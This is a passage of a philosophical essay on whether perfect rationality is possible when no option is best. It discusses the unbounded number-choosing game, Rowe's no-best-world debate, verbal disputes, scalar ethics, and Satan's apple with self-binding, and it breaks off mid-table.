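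| Price | Names 1,000 | Names 1,000 plus the price | Names 1,000 plus twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,500 | −500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The agent that always names 1,000 will refuse to pay 1,500, although it could pay, name 3,000 and come out 1,500 ahead. The other two agents will pay any price.

As *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* points out, the last two agents let the price affect which number they name, even though it doesn't affect what any number is worth. Economists usually advise people to ignore money they have already spent and can't recover. This advice is easy to follow when there is a best option. If the rules capped the game at a million, a rational player would name a million whatever the price had been, and would refuse to pay more than a million to play. Without a cap, no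 number is best, so the agent can base its choice on the price. But an agent that names 4,000 only because it paid 1,500 could also have named 4,000 after paying nothing.

Near-best choice limits how much an agent can lose in the game below 100. An agent that always names 99.99 will refuse to buy the game for 99.995, although it could make a small profit by naming 99.999. The profit it misses is always less than 0.01. A seller also can't charge the agent an unlimited price, because the agent can't recover a price of 0.01 or more by adding it to its usual number. The total would be at least 100, which isn't allowed.

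## Can an agent be perfect although its choice could have been better?

casebash argued that an agent cannot be perfect if another agent could outperform it, which assumes that whoever makes the better choice is the better agent. Philosophers of religion have examined this assumption in the most detail, because it bears on whether a perfect God could create a world if every possible world had a better one.

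In this debate, a possible world is a complete way that things could be. God is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and no possible being is better. Many philosophers agree with Thomas Aquinas that there is no best world. Alvin Plantinga, for instance, suggested that for any world of happy people there could be another with more of them. A creator would then be choosing among worlds instead of numbers, and for every world there would be a better one.

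### Rowe's argument

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that no perfect being could create a world in this position. His key principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. If there is no best world, every creator could have created a better one, so for every creator a better being is possible. But no possible being is better than God. So if there is no best world, no creator is God. (If there is a best world, Rowe thinks that God must create it, and so is not free to create any other.)

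Rowe claims only that a better creator is possible, not that the creator did wrong. In an earlier essay he accepted that nobody could blame a creator for making less than the best when there is no best. Casebash similarly held that a cartographer can fall short of perfection without neglecting a duty.

*God's Choice of a World* (Lougheed 2022) describes an exchange between William Hasker and Rowe. Hasker objects that failing to do better is no defect in someone who necessarily fails to do better. Rowe accepts that such a failure is a defect only if one could have done better, but he points out that this creator could have. Hasker answers that where there is no best world, every creator necessarily fails to do better than it did. This answer confuses two kinds of failure. A creator must always leave some better world uncreated, but one that made the 777th world in the series could have made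 the 778th. Rowe adds that on Hasker's view God would have no defect even if he chose a world far worse than others he could have made.

Rowe supports his principle by saying that anyone who knowingly does something less good than they could is not the best possible being. He admits that this is far from a proof. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) finds an ambiguity in the phrase "do something less good". A person can produce a worse result without acting worse, as when two doctors give the same correct treatment and only one patient recovers. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, divides the reasoning into two steps. The first is that if what a creator made could have been better, then, other things being equal, the creator's action could have been better. The second is that if the action could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the creator.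 Most replies to Rowe attack one of these steps.

### Is there a best world after all?

Rowe's argument requires that no world be the best. Klaas Kraay has proposed a candidate for the best world, a multiverse that contains every universe worth creating and no others. Removing a universe would take away something good, and adding one would bring in something not worth creating, so no change seems able to improve it.

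*In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) replies that this multiverse is impossible because some universes cannot belong to the same world. For example, Barack Obama wins the presidency in 2008 but not in 2004 in one universe, and in 2004 but not in 2008 in another. Both universes cannot be part of a single world, because one man cannot live in two universes of the same world. Kraay could use duplicates of the universes instead, but then a multiverse with two duplicates of each good universe would be better than a multiverse with one. The same is true of infinite numbers of duplicates, because for every infinite number there is a larger one. Rubio argues that there cannot be a duplicate for every infinite number either, because a plausible axiom about sets rules out a collection of things that large. Since Kraay denies that exact duplicates are possible, Rubio repeats the argument with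 universes that differ only in some trivial way, such as which infinite number a mathematician likes best.

Nevin Climenhaga argued that no world could be better than ours if God never stops creating people and each of them eventually enjoys an infinitely valuable union with God. Rubio answers that worlds of infinite value can still differ in value. Suppose two worlds each contain God, whose value is infinite, and two apples. The apples are worth 3 each in the first world, while the rotten apples in the second are worth −2 each. If we subtract the second world's value from the first's item by item, in a number system where an infinite number minus itself is zero, God's value cancels and the first world is better by 10.

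Rubio calls this a defensive project, and it shows at most that two arguments for a best world fail. The claim that there is no best world remains an assumption, though a popular one. Anyone interested in agents generally can set the dispute aside, because the number-choosing game has no best option whether or not there is a best world.

### Jove, Juno and Thor

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, argue that a better product does not imply a better agent. They imagine a good and all-powerful being, Jove, who sees that every world has a better one. He first rules out unacceptable worlds, such as worlds where somebody's life is not worth living or where some horror serves no greater good. He numbers the rest 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the worst upwards, and builds a device that picks a number at random. The device picks 777, and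 world 777 comes into being.

Juno uses an identical device in the same way, and it happens to pick 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but she is no better than he is, because neither of them controlled the number. The Howard-Snyders maintain this even though society punishes a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who gets home safely by luck. They reply that even if the first driver did a greater wrong, that alone does not make him a worse person. Similarly, if the police had caught the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer earlier, he would have killed fewer people without being a better man. In *No best world*, Leftow also rejects Rowe's principle by appealing to moral luck, the effect that things outside an agent's control have on how we judge the agent.

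A third creator, Thor, makes world 888 without using a device. If he is better than Jove, he must also be better than Juno, since she and Jove are equally good. But Juno's world is better than Thor's, so the quality of his world cannot be what makes him better.

Perhaps Thor is better than Jove because he chose deliberately, just as people would think more of a mother who compared schools for her son than of one who left the choice to chance. But if Thor rejected 777 because 888 was better, he had the same reason to reject 888 in favour of 999. Someone who followed this reasoning consistently would never create anything, so Jove refuses to follow it. And if Thor chose 888 because he likes its waterfalls, that taste does not make him more rational than Jove.

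The Howard-Snyders finally drop the device, because for any device there might be another that would have picked a better world. Jove might therefore have to choose a device arbitrarily, and if he may do that, he may also choose a world arbitrarily. They conclude that creating world 777 without a device would not have reflected badly on him.

Their story suggests that, in general, perfection is a property of an agent's reasons, procedure or character, not of the option it chooses. A perfect agent is then one that no possible agent surpasses in these respects. An agent could be perfect even in a problem where every available option is worse than another.

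The proposal explains why a lucky result from a random device does not make one player of the number-choosing game more rational than another. It also counts against casebash's comparison of two players who deliberately name x and x + 1. If both know that there is always a larger number, and both stop only because they must stop somewhere, the player who names x + 1 gets more without having reasoned better.

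### A creator with a higher threshold

In *The Problem of No Best World* (1994), Rowe answers that Jove is willing to settle for world 777, while Thor will settle for nothing below world 888. This difference is not a matter of luck, and Rowe takes it as a reason to think that Thor is morally better.

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why Thor draws the line at 888. If he has no reason, he is as arbitrary as Jove. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, he should also reject 888, because 889 is better still. He needs a reason that separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones without excluding every world. He might, for example, refuse any world that contains pointless suffering, while Jove refuses only worlds that contain lives not worth living. Thor's standard would then be higher, but if there are finitely many such standards,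 we can suppose that Jove uses the highest. To show that every creator could be surpassed, Rowe needs an endless series of ever higher standards, each of which a reasonable being could stop at. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to believe there is such a series.

Rowe continued to maintain that Thor has the higher standard. In *God and Possible Worlds*, Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed trace the later exchanges, including Edward Wierenga's attempt to make the two creators equal. In his version, each creator picks a world with infinitely many acceptable worlds above it and infinitely many below. Rowe replied that Thor could still have the higher standard, and he seems to be right. There are infinitely many integers above and below both 777 and 888, but 888 is still larger.

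Jesse Steinberg proposed a better procedure in *Why an unsurpassable being cannot create a surpassable world* (2005). In his example, Thor arbitrarily picks a fairly high number as a minimum and then lets a random device choose a world above it. Thor is more likely than Jove to create a very good world, and Steinberg thinks we can judge an agent by the procedure because the agent controls it. Since someone could always set a higher minimum, no procedure is best and no creator is morally unsurpassable.

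Steinberg's objection is stronger than it may look, because no way of picking a whole number at random, including Jove's device, can give every number the same chance. Suppose instead that Jove flips a fair coin until it lands heads and creates the world whose number equals the number of flips. Half the time he creates world 1, the worst of the acceptable worlds. A creator who adds 1,000 to the number of flips gets a world 1,000 places higher however the coin falls. The two creators use different procedures, so luck cannot explain the difference between them as it did with Juno.

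The Howard-Snyders had considered a similar creator, Jac, who discards the lower half of the acceptable worlds before using the device. They object that if he has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it every time, and so will never create anything. But they let Jove stop arbitrarily when he faced an endless series of devices for choosing devices, because he had to stop somewhere. Jac can stop discarding worlds for the same reason.

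Whether a higher threshold makes an agent better seems to depend on where the threshold comes from. If the agent simply chooses it, then choosing a threshold is another number-choosing game, and the Howard-Snyders can say, as they did about worlds, that the agent who picked the higher one need not be the better agent. But if the threshold expresses how much the agent cares about the outcome, a higher one suggests a better character. If there is also no limit to how much an agent could care, then no character is perfect, and it doesn't help to attribute perfection to the agent instead of the choice.

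Treating the threshold for an acceptable option as a choice lets an agent count as perfect even though it could have chosen better, but it also lets some poor agents count as perfect. Worlds differ in kind, so a creator can have a reason to exclude those with pointless suffering. The options in the number-choosing game differ only in size, so a player may have no reason within the game to set a threshold above 1, and one who names 1 could count as perfect. In *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, Kraay (2005) finds none of the replies published by then decisive, including the Howard-Snyders', but thinks Rowe's argument also needs more defence.

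### Permissible and perfect

Bruce Langtry defends the creator by appealing to satisficing. He imagines a powerful being who offers to add any finite number of good days to your life. There is no best number, so a correct theory of rationality should require you to pick one that is good enough. It should not then also forbid every number you could pick. Langtry reasons in the same way about morality and applies the result to God. In his view, God can create a good enough world without acting any less well than if he had created a better one.

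Kraay doubts that arguments about human beings carry over to God. Herbert Simon's case for satisficing rests on the limits of human reasoning, which God does not share. Michael Slote praises the moderation of someone who turns down a second dessert, but it would be odd to praise God as moderate for making a worse world when making a better one would have required no sacrifice. Philosophers do not even agree that human beings may satisfice in such cases. Roy Sorensen, for example, holds that there is no day on which it is permissible to drink EverBetter Wine.

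Kraay's most important objection, which would stand even if all these doubts were answered, is that showing that God may satisfice does not show that a perfect being would. Slote describes a fountain of youth whose rays give more life and happiness the closer one stands, though there is no closest place to stand. Slote thinks that several distances are rationally permissible even though closer ones would be better, which leaves a gap between being rational and being ideally rational. An agent who chooses permissibly may therefore still be less rational than another agent, but nothing could be more rational or better than God.

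Chris Tucker offers theists a different description of the choice, in which the creator aims at as much goodness as possible but settles for less because of a competing consideration, that there is no best world. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, replies that an all-knowing being would hardly adopt an aim it knows it cannot achieve. He also objects that the proposal begs the question. In Tucker's sense, a consideration counts as competing only if it really justifies choosing less, and the two sides dispute whether anything could justify a perfect being in doing so.

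That complaint is fair, but Rowe faces a similar one. His principle is that a creator who could have made a better world is surpassable, and someone who thinks perfection lies in the agent has no reason to accept it without further argument. Kraay's gap between the permissible and the perfect also matters less for ordinary agents. We can ask whether it is reasonable to name a billion without having to show that no possible agent could be more reasonable.

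### Can a perfect agent break a requirement?

Almeida (2008), in *The Metaphysics of Perfect Beings*, imagines that Thor meets the worlds one at a time. He can create the world in front of him, which ends the process, or exchange it for the next, better one. He knows the series never ends. At each step it seems he ought to exchange, but if he always does, he creates nothing, so it also seems he ought to stop. If both are requirements of rationality, he cannot avoid breaking one.

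Almeida's Rational Perfection Principle is that, necessarily, an essentially perfectly rational agent does whatever rationality requires of it. His earlier article *The Unreal Problem of No Best World* (2006) argues that the principle is invalid in models of choices with no best option, and concludes that the lack of a best world creates no problem for ideally rational agents.

This would let someone keep the strict standard and still believe in perfect agents. Naming 7 would break a requirement, but the player who named it might still be perfect. It is hard to say what would make that player perfect, though. Perfection could no longer mean doing everything rationality requires, and a player who names 1 breaks a requirement too.

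In the 2008 book, Almeida prefers to keep the Rational Perfection Principle and the Consistency Principle that a perfectly rational agent can satisfy each of its requirements. He gives up the assumption that such an agent may never create a world worse than one it would otherwise have created. On this view, rationality does not always require taking the better option, and unfamiliar cases can reveal facts about perfection that nobody would have guessed from familiar ones. He compares perfection with eyesight. For all anyone knows in advance, there may be no limit to how far a being could see, and if so, even an all-powerful being would be short-sighted.

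The later solution is the more attractive of the two because it keeps the ordinary link between being rational and doing what rationality requires. But it still needs an account of how much worse than the alternatives an agent's choice is allowed to be. Rowe raised this problem for a related argument of Almeida's. He thought the argument would let God count as unsurpassable after making a world containing only a cricket that enjoyed itself for a moment and died.

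### Rubio's paradox

Most of these writers assume that God would refuse to create some worlds because they are too bad. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, argues that this assumption leads to disaster. He uses two modest rules of choice: an option is impermissible if it is worse than some impermissible option, or if it is the worst of several available options. He adds the claim that a world is possible only if God could have created it.

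Suppose that God is not permitted to create world 10. By the first rule, he may not create any worse world either. Since a perfect being never does what is impermissible, God could not create any of these worlds, so they are not possible and not among his options. That leaves world 11 as the worst option. By the second rule, God may not create it, so it is not possible either, and world 12 becomes the worst. The argument continues through the whole series until no world is possible, including ours.

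A second version uses alpha, the principle that removing other options cannot make an acceptable option unacceptable. For any world, consider a menu containing only that world and all the better ones. That world is the worst on this menu, so God may not choose it there, and by alpha he may not choose it from the full menu either. Since this holds for every world, God may not create any world.

Rubio considers replacing the ban on worst options with a threshold for what is good enough. He objects that a threshold of 77 units of utility gives no guidance to someone who may write a cheque for any amount below $77 and values each dollar at one unit. This is a good objection to using a fixed threshold alone. A theorist could add a rule requiring a near-best option, so that this person would have to write a cheque for very nearly $77, but the rule would not help with worlds that improve without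 limit.

Rubio's own solution follows the theologian Marilyn McCord Adams, who held that God is so much greater than any creature that he has no obligations. It would then be permissible for God to create any world, however bad. Rubio adds that God can still act for reasons, because a reason can favour an action without requiring it.

This blocks the first version of the paradox, which begins by supposing that some world is impermissible. The second version doesn't suppose this, so Rubio must also hold that the rules of choice do not apply to God even when there is a worst option. The drawback is that God's perfect rationality and goodness no longer rule out any choice, even creating a world of nothing but misery.

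The second version does not depend on a premise about God, so it also applies to the number-choosing game. Adams's reason for exempting God does not cover the player, who must therefore reject alpha, accept that taking the worst option on a menu is sometimes rational, or agree that every number is an irrational choice.

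## Can the word "rational" be dropped, or kept only for comparisons?

casebash suggested to several critics that one could stop using the word "rational" and talk only about how much utility each number brings, without deciding whether naming 7 is rational. A milder proposal from the same thread is to give up "perfectly rational" but keep "more rational than".

### Arguing without the disputed word

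*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes its method from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Suppose Albert thinks that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound and Barry thinks that it doesn't. If neither may say "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears anything. Each can accept what the other says, so the argument ends. Short synonyms are also banned, since the same argument would otherwise start again with a different word. Banning words would not settle a disagreement about whether Socrates would die after drinking hemlock.

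In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers develops a similar method. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His main example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

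To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers bans the suspect word and asks the parties to state part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and this new disagreement isn't verbal, the original dispute was about more than words. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

One exception is that two people might agree about all the effects of an act and still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. If we ban "ought", "right" and every similar word, they can no longer state their disagreement, but they may still have one. Chalmers calls a concept "bedrock" if it is too basic for anyone to clarify disputes about it in simpler terms. He thinks few concepts are bedrock, but his candidates include some moral and epistemic uses of "ought".

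### The number-choosing game without "rational"

Without the word "rational", casebash's conclusion becomes "no option maximises utility", which even Viliam accepted. Usul banned "perfect" and "utility" as well, and thought this left only the claim that nobody can name the highest number because there isn't one. casebash replied that turning a claim into an obvious equivalent is a way of proving it. Usul ended up agreeing with the conclusion but was unimpressed by it.

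Silver_Swift tried the same exercise, asked what the correct course of action was, and admitted having no answer. The intuitive answers seemed to rely on an unstated penalty for using time and computing power, which the game excludes. "Correct" is close enough to "rational" that Yudkowsky's rule would ban it too. We could instead ask "Which number should I name?", but "should" may be one of Chalmers's bedrock terms, so banning more words won't settle whether the question is real.

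There is a better reason to think that the question is more than verbal. The player has to name a number or get nothing, and its utility depends on what it does. The people arguing about the squirrel can stop without settling anything, and this makes no difference to the man or the squirrel.

To find out whether the two sides disagree about more than the word, we can use another of Chalmers's techniques and replace "rational" with a new word for each meaning. A choice is rational₁ if no better option was available, and rational₂ if it brings at least a billion utility. A defender of the strict standard and a satisficer with a threshold of a billion can agree that naming a billion is rational₂ and not rational₁. If they have no further disagreement, their dispute was verbal. But the defender may add that a player who names a billion has made a mistake, while the satisficer thinks the player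 had good enough reason to stop there. Then their disagreement is about how to choose, not just about the word.

Under one version of the restriction, a player who names 1 can still be perfectly rational, and under the other the word "rational" does not apply. This difference is also only verbal if the supporters of both versions think that there is no good reason to stop at 1.

Everybody agrees that no player in the game maximises utility, so whether any player should be called "perfectly rational" is a verbal question. Which number to name and whether falling short is a fault are not verbal questions. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to mean that people should declare it over. Here they can do that only with the argument about who counts as "perfectly rational".

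### What we need the word for

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Rationality*, recommends removing "rational" from any sentence that can do without it. Saying that it is rational to believe the sky is blue tells us no more about the sky than saying that the sky is blue. Yudkowsky thinks we need the word only to talk about "cognitive algorithms", meaning general methods of thinking. For example, when one player beats another by luck alone, we may want to say that neither used a better method, which a list of their winnings doesn't show.

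We also rely on some idea of rationality when we explain what people do. When we say that Ann took an umbrella because she thought it was raining and wanted to stay dry, we assume that she tends to do what serves her desires, given her beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that to count as an agent, a creature must do some of the things that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, but need not do all of them. Ann can sometimes forget her umbrella and still be an agent. We would therefore lose explanations of this kind if we gave up every notion of rationality, but not if we gave up only perfect rationality.

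### Better and worse without right and wrong

gjm proposed to keep the comparisons and give up the ideal. Alastair Norcross has defended a similar change in ethics. Utilitarians usually hold that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative, and otherwise wrong. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, would keep the ranking of acts from better to worse and remove the line between right and wrong. If a doctor could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a distant village, Norcross's theory implies that going would be best. It does not imply that he must go, or that he is beyond criticism if he stays at home.

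Norcross argues that any such line gives too much importance to the difference between acts on either side of it. Suppose people must give at least 10% of their income to charity. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, Jones is wavering between 11% and 12%, and the extra 1% is the same sum for both. Only Smith might do wrong, but a utilitarian has just as much reason to persuade Jones to give the higher amount, because the extra money would do as much good.

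The argument also applies to a threshold in the number-choosing game. Suppose choosing a billion or more is good enough to be rational. One player is deciding between 999,999,999 and a billion, and another between one billion and two billion. Only the first player is at risk of choosing irrationally, but the second has a billion times as much to gain from good advice.

Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that this kind of argument shows only that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't care about permissibility. Smith may still have a duty that Jones has already met, even if their next gifts would do equal good. Lawlor also thinks Norcross can't justify his claim that every threshold is arbitrary. Both points are fair and leave room for a threshold, but a defender still has to find a reason to set it at a billion rather than at two in the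 number-choosing game.

### Can comparisons guide a choice?

An obvious objection to Norcross's theory is that people want to know what to do, and they can't learn from a ranking what they are required to do. Norcross answers that the ranking shows which options are better than others, and by how much. In his later book, he describes the alternative to commands as reasons of varying strength to do one thing rather than another. Lawlor accepts that such a theory can guide action to some extent, but thinks Norcross underestimates what we would lose by abolishing "ought".

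Norcross's reply works well for the doctor. One of his options is best, so he has most reason to choose it, even if nobody calls that a duty. In the number-choosing game, the player has more reason to name 8 than 7, and more reason to name 9 than 8, but there is no number that the player has most reason to name.

Comparisons still help a player who has narrowed the choice down. Someone deciding between 1 and a billion should name the billion. The size of the differences can also give a player a reason to stop. In the game below 100, the near-best standard lets a player stop once little is left to gain. This doesn't work in the original game, because the possible gain never shrinks.

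Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, allows that words such as "right" can be useful in practice, since many people find simple commands easier to follow. He suggests that what these words apply to depends on the context. We could treat "rational" the same way. It may be true to tell someone about to name 1 that naming a billion would be rational, but no longer true once somebody has suggested a trillion. This fits how people talk, but a player can't use the word to decide when to stop, because the standard rises with each new suggestion.

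### Ranking agents across problems

gjm's proposal concerned actions, but casebash wanted to compare whole agents. casebash first defined a perfectly rational agent as one more rational than any other. A reader pointed out that this should be "at least as rational as any other", and casebash agreed. Without the correction, two agents that made all the same excellent choices would prevent each other from being perfect.

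If agents have the same preferences and face the same problems, we can rank them by the expected utility of their choices. One agent is at least as rational as another if it does at least as well in every problem, and more rational if it also does better in at least one. Casebash's comparison of an agent that names x with one that names x + 1 and otherwise behaves identically fits this definition.

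Take two problems. The first offers 10 or 4, and the second offers 8 or 3. There are four possible agents.

| Agent | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

C is more rational than each of the others, and D is less rational than each of the others. But A does better than B in the first problem and worse in the second, so neither is at least as rational as the other.

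With more problems, most pairs of agents are like A and B and can't be ranked. Ten problems with two unequal options each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different agents, which form 523,776 pairs. One agent does at least as well as another throughout if, in each problem, both take the better option, both take the worse one, or only the first takes the better one. These three possibilities per problem give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The two agents are identical in 1,024 of them, which leaves 58,025 pairs that we can rank, about 11% of the total.

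We could rank every pair of agents by adding up their utilities, perhaps giving more weight to problems that agents meet more often. If A and B meet each problem once, A wins by 13 to 12. If they meet the second problem twice, B wins by 20 to 16. The ranking then depends on the agents' environment, which seems right for predicting how well they will do but odd for measuring how rational they are.

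Even when we can't rank most pairs, there may be an agent at the top. With the ten problems above, the agent that always takes the better option is at least as rational as every other. So perfect rationality doesn't require us to be able to compare every pair of agents. (Problems designed to punish particular agents raise a separate difficulty.)

As casebash argued, adding the number-choosing game leaves the ranking with no top agent. For any agent, including C, a copy that names a larger number ranks higher.

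The game also complicates some comparisons that used to be easy. Suppose C names 7 and D names 8. D still takes the worse option in both of the other problems, but C is no longer more rational than D, because D does better in the game. If we ranked agents only on problems that have an optimal option, C would again be at the top, but we would have to say which problems we mean whenever we called an agent perfectly rational.

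"More rational" may be the wrong name for this ranking, since an agent can get more without reasoning any better. "Outperforms" would be more accurate, and people who disagree about what rationality is could all use it.

### Results that assume perfect rationality

Giving up the term "perfectly rational" would be a loss for theorists, who often begin by assuming that agents are perfectly rational. One familiar claim is that extra options never leave a perfectly rational agent worse off. The proof is that the best option on the smaller menu is also on the larger one, so the best option on the larger menu must be at least as good.

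The claim fails in the number-choosing game. Suppose an agent takes the best option whenever there is one and names 7 when there is no limit. If the rules had capped the game at 8, it would have named 8, so removing all the larger numbers would have left it better off. Whatever number it names without a limit, some cap would have helped it.

A theorist who can't assume perfect rationality has to restate the claim to say that extra options do not leave the agent worse off if both menus have an optimal option and the agent takes one from each. A weaker version covers some menus with no optimal option. If the larger menu has a finite supremum and the agent always comes within 0.01 of it, extra options can't leave the agent more than 0.01 worse off. Neither version applies to the original game.

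Some predictions become impossible. If the game is capped at a million, a theorist can predict that a perfectly rational agent will pay any price below a million to play. If players may name any number below 100, what an agent will pay depends on the number it would name, although the theorist can still predict that nobody will pay 100. With no limit on the numbers, the theorist can't make even that prediction and has to find out how the agent chooses.

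In return, the longer statements show where a theorist has assumed that a best option exists. Theorists could still use "perfectly rational" as shorthand, as long as they say which problems they mean.

casebash's readers disagreed about whether it was worth looking for cases where that assumption fails. One saw little interest in inventing a world with no perfect decision-makers, because our own world works differently. Another replied that, once we know that perfect rationality depends on the rules of the game, we can investigate which rules allow it. The second reader has the better case, because a theorist who models sums of money or amounts of time as continuous can leave out the best option without inventing any new physics.

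## What happens when the choices come one after another?

In the number-choosing game, the player makes a single choice and has no best option. An agent that makes a long series of choices can have a best option every time and still have no best policy, which is a complete plan for what to do in every situation the agent might reach. If rationality applies only where an optimum exists, whether we can call such an agent rational depends on whether we judge each choice or the whole policy.

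### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible.

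Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to the case. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The utility of each piece equals its size, and expulsion lowers utility by 10. Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the next 30 seconds later, the next 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he offers them all within two minutes.

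The first piece gives Eve an extra ½ and doesn't affect whether she stays in the Garden. With or without it, she stays if she takes finitely many of the others and has to leave if she takes infinitely many. So she does better to take it, whatever she does about the rest. The same is true of every other piece. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas she would have had 0 if she had refused them all.

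Eve has no best policy. Taking only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for one piece, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. Taking one more piece is always better as long as the total stays finite, and no policy attains the supremum of 1.

Suppose first that Eve has to choose the whole combination of pieces at once. Satan argues that because each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, her combination must include every piece. Such an argument works when the options are finite. If your green trousers go better than any other pair with everything else you might wear, your best outfit must include them, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But the argument assumes that a best option exists, and Eve has no best combination, so she can reject Satan's conclusion. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she take some very large finite number of pieces.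 Where utility has no upper limit, they only rank choices from worse to better, as gjm proposed for the number-choosing game.

If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, what Eve should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse. If she is sure that her choice will not affect her later ones, she should treat those as fixed and take the piece. If she believes this every time, she should take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to get herself expelled.

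To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. All the others should do the same for their pieces, so Eve has to leave the Garden even though nobody has advised her badly.

### Binding oneself to a plan

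Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's expulsion on her inability to bind herself, not on any failure of rationality. If she could irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no others, she would stay in the Garden with almost the whole apple. An ordinary intention to stop after a million would not help, because the next piece would still be worth taking when Satan offered it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his desires, but Eve needs to bind herself even though her desires never change.

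The binding must also be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

Even if Eve can bind herself perfectly, she has no best policy. She can commit to taking a million pieces, or a million and one, and so on, and every commitment that keeps her in the Garden is worse than some other. She avoids disaster, but she now faces the same problem as someone asked to name a number below 100.

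Meacham attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem. Even if the theory would serve her well in that problem, this doesn't justify what it requires her to do in the original one.

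Meacham would excuse the theory if every theory led to disaster for an Eve who can't bind herself. But he describes one that need not, cohesive decision theory. Roughly, under this theory an agent should do whatever the best overall strategy requires of her now. Her initial beliefs and utilities determine which strategy is best. She then acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, without needing the power to bind herself.

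No strategy is best in Satan's apple, so the theory needs a weaker standard. Meacham assumes that when there is no maximum, an agent may choose anything extremely close to the supremum or, if there is no finite supremum, anything worth at least some very large number. Eve may then, for example, follow a strategy of taking the first hundred pieces and refusing the next.

However, Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. Every piece belongs to some near-best strategy, though not always the same one, so she can take them all without making a choice that the theory forbids. To be safe, she has to settle on one strategy and keep to it. Meacham says that theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do require someone who has planned to stop at a certain point to keep to that plan.

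Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle seems right, since people who can't bind themselves also need to know what to do. But theories that require Eve to keep to her plan also face an objection, because they tell her to refuse a piece that would leave her better off whatever she did afterwards, which Arntzenius and colleagues would call irrational.

### The jump in value

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the problem to discontinuity at infinity, the sudden drop that also occurs in EverBetter Wine. As Eve takes more pieces, the value of her policy rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1, but the policy at the limit, taking every piece, is worth −9. If Satan dropped the penalty, taking every piece would be worth 1 and would be the best policy. So an infinite series of choices does not cause the problem by itself.

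In another of Arntzenius and colleagues' puzzles, a Russian bank gives you roubles numbered 1 to 10 at noon, on condition that you burn the lowest-numbered rouble you have. At 12:30 it gives you the next ten on the same condition, at 12:45 the next ten, and so on, with infinitely many offers before one o'clock. Each offer leaves you nine roubles richer, so after n offers you have 9n. But at one o'clock you have none, because you burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble at some later one.

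Bartha, Barker and Hájek compare Eve to someone whose preferences run in a cycle. Philosophers often argue that such preferences are irrational because they expose a person to a money pump, a series of trades that the person makes willingly but that together leave them worse off. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet agents like her are vulnerable to money pumps too. The three philosophers consider several possible solutions, including binding and theories of how an agent's beliefs about its own choice change as it deliberates. They conclude that if these fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

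A defender of money pumps could reply that someone with a cycle of three preferences loses after three trades, whereas Eve loses only after infinitely many choices. This reply would save the argument against cycles but not McGee's argument for bounded utility, which relies on infinitely many bets.

### Judging each choice or the whole policy

If Eve's choices don't influence one another, restriction lets us judge her response to each of Satan's offers, because taking the piece is optimal, but not the whole series, because no policy is optimal.

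Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case with the opposite structure. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so on each occasion both answers are optimal. Fred says "0" every time and wins nothing. His problem does have an optimal policy, since he would have won by always saying "1".

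| What the agent does | Judged one choice at a time | Judged as a whole policy |
|---|---|---|
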